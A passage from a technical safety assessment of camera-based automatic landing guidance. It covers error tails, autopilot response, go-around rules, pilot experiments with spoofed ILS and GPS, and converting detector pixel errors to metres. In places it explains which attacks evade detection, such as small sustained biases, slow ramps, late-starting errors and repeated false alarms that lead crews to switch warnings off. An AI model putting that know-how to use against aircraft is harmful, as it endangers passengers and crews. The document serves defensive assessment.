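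The probability of 1 in 165 applies to approaches under attack. Multiplying it by an estimate of how often attacks occur would give the risk across all flights, but that estimate rarely has a sound basis. An assessor can instead fix the error caused by the attack and let wind, weight and ordinary navigation error vary, as in EASA's landing test with one variable at its worst value.

Natural errors can also repeat. Two of the 737's approaches, flown 23 hours and 56 minutes apart, exceeded the limit on total vertical error. GPS satellites return to almost the same positions in the sky after that interval, and Kaufmann and McNally found very similar error patterns on the two approaches. An error that looks random across 100 flights can be much the same each time under particular conditions. For a camera, those conditions might be a certain runway, sun angle or set of markings. Test results averaged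 over many airports can hide such a bias.

### Why the tails matter

The probabilities above assume that errors follow a normal distribution, and this assumption matters most far from the centre. Levy, Som and Greenhaw's *Analysis of Flight Technical Error on Straight, Final Approach Segments* examined 275 sideways errors from simulated Boeing 747 approaches. The errors were skewed to one side, and large ones were more common than a normal distribution predicts. A normal distribution fitted to the data gave limits that the aircraft should exceed once in 100,000 cases, but a curve that fitted better gave a rate of about once in 1,000 for the same limits.

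The errors also averaged about 50 m to one side, with a standard deviation of about 55 m. These approaches used navigation with an accuracy requirement of 0.3 nautical miles (556 m), so the error sizes do not apply to a precision approach, though the shape of the distribution might.

Popescu and colleagues list the parameters of the better-fitting curve, so the 20 m example can be repeated with that shape and the same standard deviation. Without an attack, the probability of being more than 20 m off is then about 1 in 1,500 instead of 1 in 1.9 million. With the 10 m bias, it is between 1 in 160 and 1 in 65, depending on whether the bias points towards the shorter or the longer tail. With this curve, the bias makes the deviation roughly 10 to 25 times as likely, instead of 12,000 times.

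The probability under attack therefore changes by less than a factor of three, while the probability without an attack changes by a factor of more than a thousand. This is because the probability under attack depends on the distribution at 2.5 standard deviations, where test flights provide some data, while the probability without an attack depends on it at 5, where they provide almost none. An assessor can trust the probability under attack more than a statement that the attack made an accident thousands of times more likely.

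For this reason, some requirements set a separate limit on the tail of the error distribution. ICAO requires that the total error stay within the stated navigation accuracy 95% of the time and that the probability of it exceeding twice that value be less than 1 in 100,000. Popescu and colleagues note that the second condition is usually stricter. For a normal distribution, it limits the standard deviation to 0.45 times the stated accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the first.

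More images from the same flight add little information about the tail of the error distribution. Levy and colleagues found that consecutive flight technical errors are highly correlated, because the flight management system uses past errors to correct the aircraft's path. A thousand measurements from one approach therefore contain far less information than one measurement from each of a thousand approaches. The same is true of measurements from a camera whose error persists from image to image.

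### Why the display can show zero

The autopilot steers to bring the reported deviation to zero. The reported deviation is the true deviation plus the navigation error. If an attack makes the aircraft appear 10 m further left than it is, the autopilot flies it 10 m to the right of the centreline. There, the true deviation and the induced error cancel, so the display reads zero.

A better autopilot doesn't correct a wrong position estimate from the camera. *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023) attributes navigation system error to the sensors and navigation system, and flight technical error to guidance and control. Improving the autopilot reduces only the flight technical error, so the aircraft follows the wrong path more closely. A pilot who follows a flight director also flies the wrong path if the director takes its position from the same camera.

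The 737 tests show this effect in flight, although the cause was ordinary GPS error. Above about 500 ft, the system often calculated its position with a less accurate method. When it then switched to a more accurate one, the reported position sometimes jumped. The table gives the standard deviation of each vertical quantity across the 100 approaches.

| Height | Navigation error | Deviation reported on board | True deviation |
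|---|---|---|---|
| 700 ft | 6.5 m | 1.5 m | 6.9 m |
| 600 ft | 6.5 m | 1.1 m | 6.7 m |
| 500 ft | 1.1 m | 5.7 m | 5.8 m |
| 400 ft | 0.2 m | 2.9 m | 2.9 m |
| 300 ft | 0.2 m | 3.7 m | 3.7 m |
| 200 ft | 0.1 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |

At 600 ft, the aircraft was typically several metres from the correct path, while its onboard equipment reported a deviation of about 1 m. The reported deviation rose to 5.7 m at 500 ft because the navigation had improved and now showed the existing error. Anyone judging the approach by the onboard data alone would have concluded that the aircraft flew well at 600 ft and badly at 500 ft.

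The FAA's tracking tolerances also miss errors in the indicated path, because they apply only to deviation from that path. An aircraft with a steady 10 m induced error can pass the tracking test with almost no recorded deviation. EASA's test flights also use the recorded localizer and glide path deviations. Its simulation rules are more useful here because they use the aircraft's actual deviation from the intended path and require a representative model of the guidance errors. A simulation of a camera system would show the displacement if that model included the induced error.

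### Brief and sustained errors

An aircraft takes several seconds to move sideways or change its descent path, so a brief guidance error has little effect on its position. Standards for landing aids therefore distinguish two parts of guidance error. Path following error lasts long enough to displace the aircraft. Control motion noise varies too quickly to do this, but it still moves the control surfaces and the pilot's controls. It can also affect the aircraft's attitude, according to Uganda Civil Aviation Authority regulations.

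A simple model shows how duration matters. Suppose that the autopilot closes the gap between the aircraft and the apparent path at a rate proportional to the size of the gap. If an attack suddenly shifts the apparent path by b metres, the displacement after t seconds is

displacement = b × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ is the time constant, the time the aircraft needs to cover about 63% of the shift. The example below uses a shift of 10 m and a time constant of 10 s. The true value depends on the aircraft and the autopilot, but 10 s is broadly in line with the 737, whose typical vertical deviation halved in the 8 seconds or so between 500 and 400 ft.

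| Duration of the 10 m error | Displacement when it ends |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s (one image, at 10 images per second) | 0.1 m |
| 1 s | 1.0 m |
| 5 s | 3.9 m |
| 10 s | 6.3 m |
| 30 s | 9.5 m |

When the error ends, the aircraft returns to the correct path at the same rate, with the displacement halving about every 7 seconds. A 5-second error has almost no effect on the landing if it ends 3,000 m from the threshold, but if it ends just before touchdown, the aircraft lands nearly 4 m to the side. An error that begins at a height of 100 ft and continues to touchdown lasts about 8 seconds and displaces the aircraft by 5.5 m, while one that begins at 200 ft lasts 17 seconds and displaces it by 8.2 m. An error that starts later causes less displacement but leaves less time for anyone to notice and correct it.

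Filtering the camera's output further reduces the effect of short errors. If a filter with a 2 s time constant smooths the position estimate before it reaches the autopilot, a 10 m error in a single image shifts the estimate by about 0.5 m and moves the aircraft by no more than about 7 cm. A constant error passes through the filter in full after a short delay. An attack that fools the network in one image out of a hundred is therefore much less serious than one that produces the same shift in every image, even if both have the same maximum error.

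The displayed deviation follows the opposite pattern. In the model, a sudden 10 m shift first appears in full, then fades as the aircraft moves, to 0.5 m after 30 seconds. A shift that grows gradually may never show much on the display. At 0.2 m per second, the shift reaches 10 m after 50 seconds, but the displayed deviation never exceeds 2 m, which is 0.03 dots on an ILS-style display at a height of 200 ft. The FAA's tests for undetected satellite errors include both such ramps and constant biases, and a test of a camera system would need both.

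Real aircraft do not follow the model exactly. On the two approaches that broke the vertical limit, the jump in reported position and the autopilot's slow response caused the 737 to overshoot the glide path before it settled. An error that changes direction at the wrong moments could make such overshoots larger, so the induced error is not a strict upper bound on the displacement. To find the bound, an assessor must simulate the particular aircraft and autopilot. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) describes one such method, which searches for the largest sensor errors that a simulated aircraft tolerates and compares them with the errors of its vision system.

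## Decision heights and the rules for going around

When an autopilot follows a false position, the deviation display can read zero, so the crew may have to learn of the error from another source. Whether they do so in time depends partly on how low they may descend without seeing the runway, and partly on which rules and warnings make them go around.

### Decision height and visibility

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2237* (European Commission, 2021) contains the European limits on decision height and brings European rules closer to the ICAO standards. The US limits are in *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (FAA, 2018). Both documents also set a minimum runway visual range (RVR), an instrument-based estimate of how far a pilot can see along the runway.

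| Category | Decision height | Lowest RVR, Europe | Lowest RVR, US | Time to aiming point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft (61 m) or higher | 550 m | 1,800 ft (550 m) | 17 s |
| II | below 200 ft, down to 100 ft (30 m) | 300 m | 1,000 ft (300 m) | 8 s from 100 ft |
| III, with a decision height | below 100 ft, usually at least 50 ft (15 m) | below 300 m, or no limit | 600 ft (175 m) | 4 s from 50 ft |
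| III, without one | none | below 300 m, or no limit | 300 ft (75 m) | – |

The times assume the 3-degree path and 70 m/s ground speed used earlier. The flare adds a few seconds. With special authorisation, US operators may fly some Category I approaches to a decision height of 150 ft, which leaves 12 seconds before touchdown.

In the lowest permitted visibility, the crew may not see the runway itself at the Category I decision height. The threshold is then 860 m ahead, beyond the 550 m visual range, so they rely on the approach lights in front of it. The threshold comes into view at a height of about 45 m, 12 seconds before the aircraft reaches the aiming point. On a Category II approach, the threshold is 280 m ahead at a height of 100 ft, just within the 300 m visual range.

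Fog limits an ordinary camera in much the same way. A network that looks for runway corners would have nothing to detect at 200 ft in the lowest Category I visibility. A system that uses such a camera throughout the approach therefore needs better visibility than the minimum, which also lets the crew see the runway earlier.

The time left limits how much of an error the crew can correct. Suppose that they need 3 seconds to recognise the error and decide what to do, and that they want the wings level for the last 4 seconds. To move the aircraft sideways, they bank 5 degrees one way and then 5 degrees the other. The distance moved is

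sideways correction = a × t² ÷ 4

where t is the time available for the manoeuvre and a is the sideways acceleration, 0.86 m/s² at this bank angle. If the aircraft is too high, they can increase the descent rate from 3.7 to 5.1 m per second (1,000 ft per minute), a common upper limit.

| Height when the error becomes visible | Time for the manoeuvre | Sideways correction | Downward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
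| 300 ft | 18 s | 69 m | 25 m |
| 200 ft | 10 s | 20 m | 14 m |
| 100 ft | 1 s | under 1 m | 2 m |
| 50 ft | none | none | none |

The sideways figures ignore the time the aircraft takes to roll, so the true values are smaller. At the Category I decision height, a crew could probably still correct a sideways error of 10 m but not one of 30 m. At 100 ft, they can do little but accept the aircraft's position or go around.

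### Stabilised-approach gates

The earliest reason to go around is usually an unstable approach. An approach is stabilised when the aircraft is on the correct path, at the correct speed and ready to land, and needs only small corrections. Airlines set heights, called gates, by which the crew must have stabilised the approach.

Widely used criteria published by the Flight Safety Foundation in 2000 require a go-around if the aircraft is not stabilised by 1,000 ft in cloud or poor visibility, or by 500 ft in good visibility. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) proposed a version for airlines to trial. Under this version, the crew should have the landing gear and flaps set by 1,000 ft and be fully stable by 500 ft, but a go-around becomes mandatory only at 300 ft.

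| Check | 2000 criteria | 2017 proposal | Relies on the camera if it supplies the guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed path | within one dot on an ILS approach | within one dot for Category I ILS, half of full scale for satellite approaches | yes |
| Path by eye | – | 2.75 to 3.25 degrees by the runway's path lights, and lined up by 300 ft | no |
| Airspeed | from the reference landing speed to 20 knots above it | from the reference speed to 10 knots above it | no |
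| Descent rate | at most 1,000 ft per minute | the same | no |
| Heading and pitch | small changes only | the same | indirectly |
| Landing gear and flaps | set for landing | the same | no |

At a height of 500 ft, one dot of deviation is about 96 m sideways and 18 m vertically, so the check against the displayed path is loose even when the guidance is correct. The check also cannot detect an error in the camera that supplies the guidance.

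The airspeed and descent-rate checks use other sensors, but they may not reveal the error either. An aircraft flying 10 m to the side of the correct path and parallel to it has a normal speed and descent rate. A false path with the wrong slope could also pass, because at 70 m/s a descent of 1,000 ft per minute corresponds to a slope of about 4.1 degrees, more than a degree steeper than the correct path. The limit on heading and pitch changes is more useful against an estimate that jumps around, because the autopilot would have to manoeuvre to follow it.

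The check by eye uses a precision approach path indicator (PAPI), a row of four lights beside the runway. On the correct path, the pilot sees two red and two white. More white lights mean the aircraft is too high, and more red lights mean it is too low. The proposed tolerance of 0.25 degrees is one twelfth of the path angle, so a steady vertical error exceeds it once the correct height is less than 12 times the error. A 10 m error exceeds the tolerance below 120 m (394 ft), which is 33 seconds before the aiming point, and a 5 m error exceeds it below 60 m, 16 seconds before that point. A pilot may notice the error later than this, because the lights change colour in steps.

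### Deviation alerts

Between the gates, the pilot not flying calls out deviations in speed or path. Some aircraft also give automatic alerts when a deviation exceeds a set value. That value depends on the design, so an assessor should take it from the aircraft's documentation.

An alert based on the camera's estimate does not trigger while the autopilot holds the false path. A separate ILS receiver can provide an alert that is independent of the camera, but a limit suited to normal flying may be too coarse to catch a 10 m sideways error, which barely moves the localizer needle.

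Some warnings use neither the camera nor the ILS. The FAA describes aircraft that compare their course on final approach with the published one, and may disconnect the autopilot if the two differ by more than about 3 or 4 degrees. This check could catch guidance towards a runway with a different heading, but not towards a parallel runway or a point beside the correct runway. The ground proximity warning system measures height above the ground directly with a radio altimeter, and can warn when the ground rises towards the aircraft too quickly. On flat terrain, an aircraft descending normally towards the grass beside a runway would not trigger that warning.

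### Visual reference

At the decision height, the crew compare the aircraft's position with what they see outside. They don't normally use the camera to measure this height either. They normally use a radio altimeter on Category II approaches and on Category III approaches with a decision height, and air pressure on Category I approaches. An attack on the camera therefore leaves the decision height unchanged.

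The pilot's view outside does not depend on the network's estimate, but some attacks can affect both. If an attacker alters only the digital image, the pilot still sees the real runway, but if the attacker alters the scene, for example with false markings, the pilot may see them too. A pilot using an enhanced flight vision system looks at a sensor image instead of relying on natural vision alone. If the network uses the same sensor, a fault or an attack on that sensor can affect both the pilot's image and the network's estimate, although the pilot still judges the image separately.

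The precision of the visual check depends on the weather. According to the FAA, at the lowest visibility allowed for a Category III approach with a decision height, the pilot can see enough to verify the aircraft's position but not to land by eye alone. For Category III approaches without a decision height, the FAA doesn't require the crew to see anything before touchdown.

Blajev and Curtis found that most airlines require a touchdown on the centreline, but few state how large a deviation should lead to a go-around. They proposed going around if all the main wheels are on the same side of the centreline. For the medium-sized airliner used earlier, that means an offset of more than about 4.5 m, whereas the certification limit allows 16.8 m. A crew applying this rule could reject a landing within the certification limit, but they would have to judge the offset just before touchdown.

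### Failure warnings

Automatic landing systems also warn the crew when they fail, and the required response depends on the design. When a fail-passive system fails, it does not push the aircraft off its path, but it may be unable to complete the landing. The crew must then generally go around, whatever the aircraft's height. The pilot may continue if that is safer, and if the failure occurs high enough, the crew may be able to continue to a higher decision height.

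A fail-operational system can complete the landing after any single component fails. The operator sets an alert height for the system at or below 200 ft. If a redundant part fails above that height, the crew must go around. If it fails below that height, the remaining equipment can finish the landing.

These rules help against an attack only if the equipment treats the attack as a failure. If the network reports a plausible but false position, every component may appear to work normally.

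Redundant autopilots don't solve this problem by themselves. One arrangement that the FAA accepts has three autopilots, so that two can still be compared if one fails. If all three use the same wrong camera estimate, they will follow the same wrong path, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Detecting it requires a separate navigation source, and any warning then depends on how the aircraft compares that source with the camera estimate.

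### How often crews abandon unstable approaches

Crews rarely go around when the stabilised-approach rules require it. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that about 3% of those end in a go-around. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and crews would go around on about 12 of them.

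To find out why, Blajev and Curtis drew on two international surveys, one of pilots and one of airline managers. Pilots considered the existing criteria unrealistic, and managers seldom acted when crews ignored them. Crews who went around were about four times as likely to have talked about the problem during the approach. Most of those who continued had never explicitly decided to do so.

The 3% figure shows that a broken limit does not guarantee a go-around. A safety assessment that relies on the crew to respect a gate should therefore use a measured compliance rate for that operator. The figure does not mean that crews would miss 97% of attacks. Pilots on an unstable approach often know what is wrong, such as a slightly high speed, and expect to correct it before landing, which is a different problem from instruments that disagree with the view outside.

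The gates also miss errors that begin after the aircraft has passed the last one. A Flight Safety Foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft left the runway, found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. In just over half of all the excursions, the approach was stable and the problem arose only during landing. A camera error that begins at 100 ft would also come after the last gate.

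### Pilots' responses to false guidance

The closest experimental evidence on how crews respond to false landing guidance comes from attacks on radio navigation. In *A View from the Cockpit*, a 2020 security conference paper, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested 30 Airbus A320 pilots, who all held a current qualification or had recently moved to larger Airbus aircraft. Each pilot flew four simulated flights of about 30 minutes, one for practice and then three with different attacks.

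One attack replaced the ILS glide slope with a false one that led to a point 2.05 km further along the runway direction. It did not affect the localizer. The false path had the normal slope, so the descent rate did not reveal the attack, but the aircraft was 107 m (352 ft) too high throughout. The researchers expected most pilots to follow the false path until they came out of cloud at about 1,000 ft.

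On the first approach, 26 of the 30 pilots went around. The other four also noticed that they were too high, but could see the runway well enough to correct the path and land. The go-arounds began at an average height of 930 ft, with a standard deviation of 236 ft. Many pilots said that everything had seemed normal at first and that the problem became more obvious once they could see the PAPI lights.

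For their next approach, most of the 26 pilots avoided the false glide slope:

| Next approach | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Satellite-based area navigation | 9 |
| Localizer only | 8 |
| Visual | 6 |
| Guidance from a radar controller | 2 |
| Radio beacon | 1 |

Three of the 26 went around again and landed on their third attempt. The pilots could avoid the glide slope because they had other ways to land. Some said that low fuel might have left them only one more approach.

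The result is encouraging for large errors in good visibility, but it is much weaker evidence for small ones, because the 107 m error was three to ten times the Category I vertical alert limit. An error of that size exceeds the proposed 0.25-degree visual tolerance at any height below about 4,200 ft, so it was far outside the tolerance when the aircraft left the cloud. A 10 m error would not have exceeded the tolerance until the aircraft was below 400 ft.

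The test conditions may also have made detection easier or harder than on real flights. The pilots knew that the study concerned cyber attacks on aircraft systems, though not which systems or when, and this may have made them more suspicious. But each flew alone, without the second pilot who would normally monitor the approach. The simulator consisted of two desktop computers with generic controls and software for a larger Airbus, the A330. Afterwards, 28 of the 30 pilots said they would respond the same way in a real aircraft.

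Several pilots thought the attack would be harder to handle in poor visibility, because they would have fewer references to compare with the glide slope. Some also considered a false touchdown point before the runway much more dangerous than one beyond the correct point. Smith and colleagues did not test poor visibility or a touchdown point before the runway.

A later experiment removed the view outside. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied 30 student pilots in a moving simulator of a Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft. In one of the three scenarios, an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, the researchers altered the displayed course to lead to the parallel runway, 19L, instead of the planned 19R, and raised the displayed airspeed.

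Across all three scenarios, the pilots took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond. The average was 52 seconds for beginners, 47 for those with a private licence and 42 for those with a commercial licence or instructor rating. All the pilots first assumed that a navigation or radio instrument had failed. On the airliner approach used here, an aircraft 46.7 seconds from the aiming point is at a height of about 560 ft. If an error began below that height and the crew took that long to respond, the aircraft would reach the ground before they responded.

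This comparison is only a rough guide. The paper does not give a separate average for the approach, and the aircraft, pilots and signs of the attack all differ from those in an airliner. Airspeed comes from air-pressure sensors, so false satellite signals alone would not change it. Some pilots may have responded to an airspeed clue that a real attack of this kind would not produce. The simulator also kept showing the true position on a map, but it left out automatic alarms and air traffic control, which might have helped.

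The difference between experience levels also needs confirmation. Durieux and colleagues report it as highly significant, but they give a critical value of 7.71 for the test, when the correct value for three groups with 30 pilots in total is about 3.4.

Neither experiment included a vision system, so they didn't test how much pilots would trust one or whether they would notice its errors. A camera's error may change with distance, lighting or the appearance of the runway, whereas the false glide slope stayed at a constant offset. Pilots may also find it harder to dismiss guidance drawn over an image of the runway than a needle that conflicts with the PAPI lights.

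The results apply even less to an aircraft with no pilot. In the glide slope test, people resolved the conflict by looking outside and choosing another way to land. An uncrewed aircraft would need another system to do both. If that system read the PAPI lights through the same camera, one attack might affect both the guidance and the check.

### Unnecessary go-arounds and landings on false guidance

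An attack can cause an unnecessary go-around or lead the crew to continue a landing on false guidance. These outcomes have such different consequences that an assessor should count them separately.

The direct cost of an unnecessary go-around is fairly small. Smith and colleagues estimate that a missed approach by a Boeing 737-800 uses 127 kg more fuel than a completed one, and that the second approach uses another 230 kg. At January 2019 prices, this extra fuel cost about $216 in total. If the aircraft diverts to another airport, the cost rises to between £10,000 and £80,000, according to a UK Civil Aviation Authority estimate they cite.

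Repeated go-arounds also reduce capacity. If every aircraft needed two approaches to land, a runway that normally handled 30 landings an hour would handle about 15. Controllers would probably notice the pattern and stop using the affected guidance, as Smith and colleagues expect after repeated attacks on an ILS.

A go-around has its own risks, including a higher risk of losing control of the aircraft than in other phases of flight. In the surveys reported by Blajev and Curtis, pilots said that about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. A system that abandons the approach at every small disagreement between sensors would therefore exchange the risk of continuing the approach for the risk of going around.

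False alarms can also lead crews to disable a warning system. In another test by Smith and colleagues, a false terrain alarm sounded at about 500 ft. On the first approach, 20 of the 30 pilots went around and the other ten landed. On the second approach, 11 of the 20 who had gone around switched the warning system off, eight landed with the alarm sounding, and one went around again, then switched the system off on the third approach. An attacker might similarly trigger a camera-based cross-check repeatedly until crews ignored it, and then attack the main guidance.

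A landing continued on false guidance can end beside the runway, short of it or too far along it. The most dangerous errors are large enough to put the aircraft outside its landing limits but too small, or too late, for the crew to notice and correct. An error of a metre or two may leave the aircraft within those limits, while a very large error may be obvious, as the 107 m height error was, and lead to a go-around or a visual correction. In clear weather with an alert crew, the range of dangerous errors may be narrow. Without a pilot, a visible runway or an independent source of position, even a very large error could go uncorrected all the way to the ground.

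## Converting a runway-detection error from pixels to metres

Landing requirements and limits on what a crew can correct are in metres, but a neural network's errors in an image are in pixels. The conversion depends on the camera, the distance to the runway and the source of the aircraft's orientation. With the example camera below, a 20-pixel error in the position of the runway threshold corresponds to about 2 m at a height of 60 m and 14 m at a distance of 5,000 m.

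### The angle covered by one pixel

The usual starting point is the pinhole model, which treats the lens as a single point through which all light passes on its way to the sensor. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, use it to predict where runway corners appear:

image position = focal length × sideways distance ÷ forward distance

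The vertical position follows the same formula, with height in place of sideways distance. Dividing the size of a pixel by the focal length gives the angle that one pixel covers, and multiplying that angle by the range gives metres:

angle per pixel = pixel size ÷ focal length

error in metres = range × angle per pixel × error in pixels

A camera with a 25 mm lens and pixels 3.4 micrometres wide covers 0.0034 ÷ 25 = 0.000136 radians per pixel, which is 0.136 milliradians or 0.0078 degrees. At a range of 1,000 m, one pixel therefore spans 0.136 m. The angle each pixel covers shrinks away from the centre of the image and is about 7% smaller 2,000 pixels out.

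The pixels in this formula must be those of the image in which the error was measured. Software often shrinks an image before passing it to the network. If the width drops from 4,096 to 1,024 pixels, each pixel covers four times the angle. The Daedalean prototype enlarges the detector's box to three times its size and resizes the result to 128 × 128 pixels. If each side triples, the crop spans 135 m at the threshold of a 45 m wide runway, so one crop pixel covers about 1 m there at any range. The error can be smaller than that, because a network can locate an edge to within a fraction of a pixel. But an assessor who applied the full camera image's angle per pixel to an error measured in the crop would underestimate the error in metres, by a factor of about nine at a height of 60 m with the example camera.

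### Sideways and vertical errors

The examples use the 25 mm camera, a flat runway 3,000 m long and 45 m wide, and a 3-degree path that crosses the threshold at a height of 15 m. When the aircraft is at a height of 60 m, the threshold is (60 − 15) ÷ tan 3° ≈ 860 m away and the far end is 3,860 m away.

Suppose that the aircraft is 16 m to one side of the centreline, the horizontal accuracy required for a Category I satellite approach. Compared with the view from the centreline, the two near corners move by

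16 ÷ (860 × 0.000136) = 137 pixels

The far corners move by 30 pixels, because they are 4.5 times as far away. The same calculation applies to a vertical displacement of 4 m, the strictest vertical accuracy for Category I.

| Distance to threshold | Height | One pixel at the threshold | 16 m sideways: near / far corners | 4 m vertically: near / far corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 860 m | 60 m | 0.12 m | 137 / 30 pixels | 34 / 8 pixels |
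| 2,000 m | 120 m | 0.27 m | 59 / 24 pixels | 15 / 6 pixels |
| 5,000 m | 277 m | 0.68 m | 24 / 15 pixels | 6 / 4 pixels |

At 5,000 m, an error of 6 pixels at the near corners uses up the whole vertical allowance, while at 860 m it takes 34 pixels. An attack that moves the corners by a fixed number of pixels therefore causes its largest error in metres far from the runway, where the crew have the most time to correct it.

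### Distance along the approach

From straight ahead, a camera measures its distance from the runway much less precisely than its sideways position. The main clue to distance is the apparent width of the runway. At 860 m the threshold is 385 pixels wide, and at 5,000 m it is only 66 pixels wide. An error of one pixel in that width changes the estimated distance by

distance error = range² × angle per pixel ÷ runway width

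This gives 2.2 m at 860 m, 12 m at 2,000 m and 76 m at 5,000 m. The last figure is more than 100 times the sideways error from one pixel at the same range.

Height and distance are also hard to separate, because the threshold moves down in the image both when the aircraft climbs and when it gets closer. At 5,000 m, being 4 m too high moves the near corners by the same amount as being 72 m closer. The two differ mainly in the width of the threshold, which grows by about one pixel if the aircraft is closer and stays the same if it is higher. At 860 m, the equivalent change in distance is 57 m and widens the threshold by 27 pixels, so the software can tell the two apart much more easily.

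A single camera cannot measure absolute size either, because a runway twice as wide and twice as far away looks the same. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore take the runway width from a database. If the database lists the 45 m runway as 43 m wide, every estimated distance is 4.4% too small. At the 60 m point, the software would place the aircraft 822 m from the threshold at a height of 57.3 m. The angle from the threshold up to the aircraft stays correct, and the estimated position is only 0.7 m below the 3-degree path.

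A scale error of this kind therefore has little effect on guidance if height and distance both come from the camera. If the height comes from another instrument, the errors no longer cancel, and each metre of distance error shifts the apparent path by 5 cm vertically. The 76 m error at 5,000 m then becomes a path error of 4 m.

### When a change of heading looks like a displacement

Turning the camera moves every corner by nearly the same number of pixels, whatever its distance, whereas moving the aircraft sideways shifts near corners more than far ones. Software that estimates both heading and position from the image relies on this difference:

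sideways displacement = (near shift − far shift) × angle per pixel × R × (R + L) ÷ L

Here R is the distance to the threshold and L is the length of the runway. One pixel of difference between the near and far shifts corresponds to 0.15 m at 860 m, 0.45 m at 2,000 m and 1.8 m at 5,000 m.

If an attack moves all four corners sideways by 137 pixels, the near and far corners shift equally, so the software estimates a turn of 1.1 degrees and almost no change in sideways position. If the orientation comes from inertial sensors instead, the software can fit the shift only by changing its estimate of the aircraft's position. The table repeats the calculation at each range, using the shift that a true 16 m displacement would cause at the near corners. The calculation assumes that the software gives every corner equal weight and chooses the position with the smallest squared mismatch.

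| Distance to threshold | Shift of all corners | Result if heading comes from the image | Result if heading comes from another sensor | Remaining mismatch: near / far corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 860 m | 137 pixels | 1.1° turn | 18.6 m sideways | 23 / 101 pixels |
| 2,000 m | 59 pixels | 0.46° turn | 19.3 m sideways | 12 / 30 pixels |
| 5,000 m | 24 pixels | 0.18° turn | 18.7 m sideways | 4 / 6 pixels |

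The last column applies to the case with a separate heading sensor and gives the distance between the corners the network reported and the corners the fitted position would produce. At 860 m, the mismatch at the far corners is 101 pixels, which a consistency check could easily detect. At 5,000 m, the mismatch is only 4 to 6 pixels, so ordinary detection errors could hide it.

A separate heading sensor makes the position estimate less sensitive to small random errors in the corners, but it adds its own error. A 0.1-degree error in the sensor's heading or the camera's mounting angle moves the estimated position sideways by 1.7 m at 860 m and 10 m at 5,000 m.

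Pitch and bank cause similar confusion. Shifting every corner vertically by 34 pixels looks like a pitch change of 0.27 degrees. Bank is harder to separate from sideways position because both tilt the runway's centreline in the image. The main difference is that bank also tilts the threshold line. At 5,000 m, a bank of 0.9 degrees puts one near corner one pixel higher than the other, and mistaking that bank for a displacement would move the estimated position about 4 m sideways.

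Balduzzi and colleagues reduced the confusion by having the network estimate features other than corners. One is the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if extended to the horizon. Its place in the image depends on the aircraft's heading and pitch but not on its position. Height comes from the angle between the edges, which for the runway here is 41 degrees at a height of 60 m and 9 degrees at 277 m. Climbing 4 m narrows that angle by 2.4 degrees at 60 m but by only 0.13 degrees at 277 m. Their analysis, for a 30 m wide runway, also found that errors in the angle affected height most when the aircraft was far away and high. The estimates were robust within 1 km if the aircraft was aligned with the runway.

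For other geometries, an assessor can use a general formula that Valentin and colleagues derive by treating the projection as linear around the estimated position:

position error = (JᵀWJ)⁻¹JᵀW × corner errors

The matrix J lists how many pixels each corner coordinate moves per metre of aircraft movement, and W contains the weight given to each coordinate. If the software also estimates orientation, J needs three more columns for heading, pitch and bank. The result is reliable only for small errors, so for a large induced shift the assessor should run the altered corners through the system's own pose software.

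### Converting an overlap score

Most studies of runway detectors report a score based on intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not overlap.

At the 60 m point, the true box around the example runway is 385 pixels wide and 399 pixels tall. A box of the same size placed 43 pixels too far to the right has an IoU of 0.8. A correctly centred box that is 12% too wide and too tall has the same score. If the software took the near corners from the shifted box and the heading from another sensor, it would place the aircraft about 5 m to the left of its true position. The enlarged box would cause no sideways error, but it would make the runway look 12% wider, so the software would underestimate the distance by about 90 m.

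For a box of the correct size that is only shifted sideways, the conversion is simple:

sideways error = runway width × (1 − IoU) ÷ (1 + IoU)

The formula does not include distance because the box and the pixel error shrink at the same rate as distance increases. Vertical errors are different because the height of the box depends on the aircraft's height and the runway's length.

| Distance to threshold | True box | Sideways error at IoU 0.8 | Vertical error at IoU 0.8 | IoU for a 4 m vertical error |
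|---|---|---|---|---|
| 860 m | 385 × 399 pixels | 5.0 m | 5.2 m | 0.84 |
| 2,000 m | 165 × 264 pixels | 5.0 m | 8.0 m | 0.89 |
| 5,000 m | 66 × 153 pixels | 5.0 m | 11.5 m | 0.93 |

Many benchmarks count a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. On this runway, a detection can be shifted sideways by up to 15 m at any distance and still count as correct. It can also be shifted vertically by 15 m at a distance of 860 m, and by 35 m at 5,000 m. An attack could therefore cause a vertical error several times the Category I allowance without changing the number of correct detections.

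Different errors can produce the same fall in mean IoU. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.8, every box may have moved a little further off, raising the sideways error from 2.4 m to 5 m. The detector could also have missed the runway completely in one image out of nine and performed as before in the rest. A filter would probably fill in the missed detections, but it would pass on a steady 5 m shift in full.

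In systems that predict corners separately, the box may not directly affect position. The corners can be wrong even when the box is perfect, or accurate when the box is loose but still contains the whole runway. Corner scores are more useful to an assessor, but they also depend on scale. The score used to train the network of Klushyn and colleagues divides each corner's error by the apparent size of the runway. For the example runway, the same score corresponds to an error in metres about 1.5 times as large at 5,000 m as at 860 m. An assessor should ask for the size and direction of each corner's error in pixels, and the range of each image.

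### Accuracy without an attack

An error caused by an attack adds to the errors the system already makes, so an assessor also needs to know how accurate the system is in normal use. Published studies measure this accuracy in such different ways that their results cannot be ranked.

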